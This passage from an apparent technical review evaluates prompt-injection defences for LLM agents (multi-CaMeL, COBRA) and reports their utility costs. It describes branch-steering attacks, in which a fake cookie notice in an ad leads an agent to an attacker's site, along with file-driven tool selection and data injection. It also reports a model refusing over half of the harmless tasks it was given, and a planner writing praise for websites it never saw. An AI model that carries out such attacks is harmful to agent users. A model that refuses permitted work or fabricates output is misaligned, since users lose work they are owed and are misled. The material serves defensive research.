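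An adaptive attacker should have more trouble with multi-CaMeL than with defences that rely on a model's judgement. If the interpreter enforces its rule, the planners never read the injected text, so rewording it cannot persuade them. The attacker would have to look for errors in the tracking or for ways to mislead the quarantined models, and the tests included neither search.

### The cost in completed tasks

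The researchers measured utility on MultiAgentDojo and AssetOpsBench. In AssetOpsBench, an orchestrator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment, and a language model judges the answers. The researchers excluded 29 of the 141 AssetOpsBench tasks because the necessary data did not exist. Each cell below gives the share of ordinary tasks completed with no defence, then with CaMeL in each agent, then with multi-CaMeL.

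| Model | AssetOpsBench | MultiAgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% → 67% → 68% | 69% → 54% → 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% → 82% → 80% | 87% → 73% → 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% → 64% → 48% | 78% → 38% → 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% → 55% → 51% | 76% → 42% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64% → 21% → 27% | 28% → 13% → 7% |

On AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL in each agent lowered average utility by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. On MultiAgentDojo, the drops were 23.5 and 8.7 points, which together cut average utility by almost half. The multi-CaMeL protocol itself reduces utility less than CaMeL does, but a company moving from an undefended team to multi-CaMeL would incur both losses.

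Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra drop in scores on AssetOpsBench modest and note that the error ranges for the two versions of CaMeL overlap on every model, but overlapping ranges do not rule out a real difference. GPT-4.1 scored 16 points lower with multi-CaMeL, a larger drop than chance would usually produce with 112 tasks. Flash Lite scored 6 points higher, which makes the average drop smaller.

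Stronger models generally lost fewer points, although Fable 5 still lost 20 on AssetOpsBench. Most failures occurred because the planner had to finish its program before it saw any data, the same restriction that makes safe replanning difficult. Sometimes a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The parent's program then used the wrong data because its planner had not anticipated the substitution.

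Counting completed tasks can also miss a loss of quality. The paper describes a multi-CaMeL run of the website task as complete, but the planner could not read the websites, so it wrote the feedback in advance and complimented one owner on a clean design it had not seen. The run with CaMeL in each agent was no better, since its "feedback" was the web page itself. Multi-CaMeL would have allowed a quarantined model to read the pages and write real feedback, but the planner did not use this option.

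#### Fable 5's refusals

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks on MultiAgentDojo. The researchers suggest that it associated the benchmark with attacks and became overcautious. With those tasks excluded, multi-CaMeL lowers the model's utility only from 91% to 84%.

That smaller figure may understate the loss CaMeL caused. Without a defence, Fable 5 completed 67 of all 97 tasks and 41 of the 45 that remained after the exclusion, so it completed 26 of the 52 excluded tasks. The researchers may have excluded a task if the model refused it under any of the three arrangements. If some refusals happened only under CaMeL, excluding those tasks hides part of the loss. Over all 97 tasks, the loss was 16.5 points.

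### Choosing between planned branches

Control-flow integrity limits an attacker to the branches in the plan, which is little protection if one of those branches is harmful. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) use the term "branch steering" for attacks that push an agent into such a branch. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen and has to prepare for many possibilities, so its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. One common branch closes cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site without leaving its plan.

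In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks in 74 cases. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the version of CaMeL for computer use. The researchers designed the cases around harmful branches, so these rates do not show how common such branches are in practice. Their defence, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the run, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. It stopped every attack on the benchmark and kept 97% of utility. COBRA does not check whether the agent has seen the screen correctly, so a false notice can still select the wrong branch if the result stays within that branch's limits.

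A plan can contain a branch for every tool. Garby and colleagues gave a CaMeL agent the task of reading a file and following its instructions precisely. The planner could not read the file, so it wrote a program that matched whatever the file contained to the corresponding tool. Every tool call was in the plan, so control-flow integrity held, but whoever wrote the file could choose which tools ran. Two attacks succeeded this way with the security policies off.

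CaMeL defends against such attacks with policies on data, but Peters-Gill and colleagues switched these off in all their tests because the results would otherwise depend on which policies they chose. That is sensible for a study of control flow, but multi-CaMeL's 0.0% is therefore little evidence of how it handles attacks that only change data, such as the swap of Bob's address.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests data attacks in which planted text makes a model misread where one field ends and another begins. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% against single-agent CaMeL without policies. Turning on the normal policies lowered the success rate only to 23.1%, because values lost their tags when the quarantined model extracted them. A strict mode, which also tracks the indirect influence of untrusted data through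 conditions, stopped all the attacks.

Policies also reduce utility. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed 32 of 48 runs on one model and 34 on another without policies, but only 18 on each with them. Their own agent, with tracking always on, completed 36 of 48 on its best models, partly because the planner could approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance. Both attacks that succeeded against it exploited such an approval.

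A stricter standard than control-flow integrity would require that changing the untrusted text never changes what the agent does. Multi-CaMeL does not meet this standard, and no assistant that answers email could, because its replies depend on what the emails say. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes a standard between the two, which compares the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan but never obeys planted instructions. A leak counts against the real agent only if the imaginary one would not have it. For example, if an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar does not count against it, but one that also obtains a password reset code does.

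Dongol uses computer-checked proofs to show that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if, once the agent first reads untrusted text, software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The result assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call. The user loses those tools too, so an agent protected this way could read an email but not reply to it. Using separate agents to read and send might avoid that loss, but the proofs do not cover systems with more than one agent.
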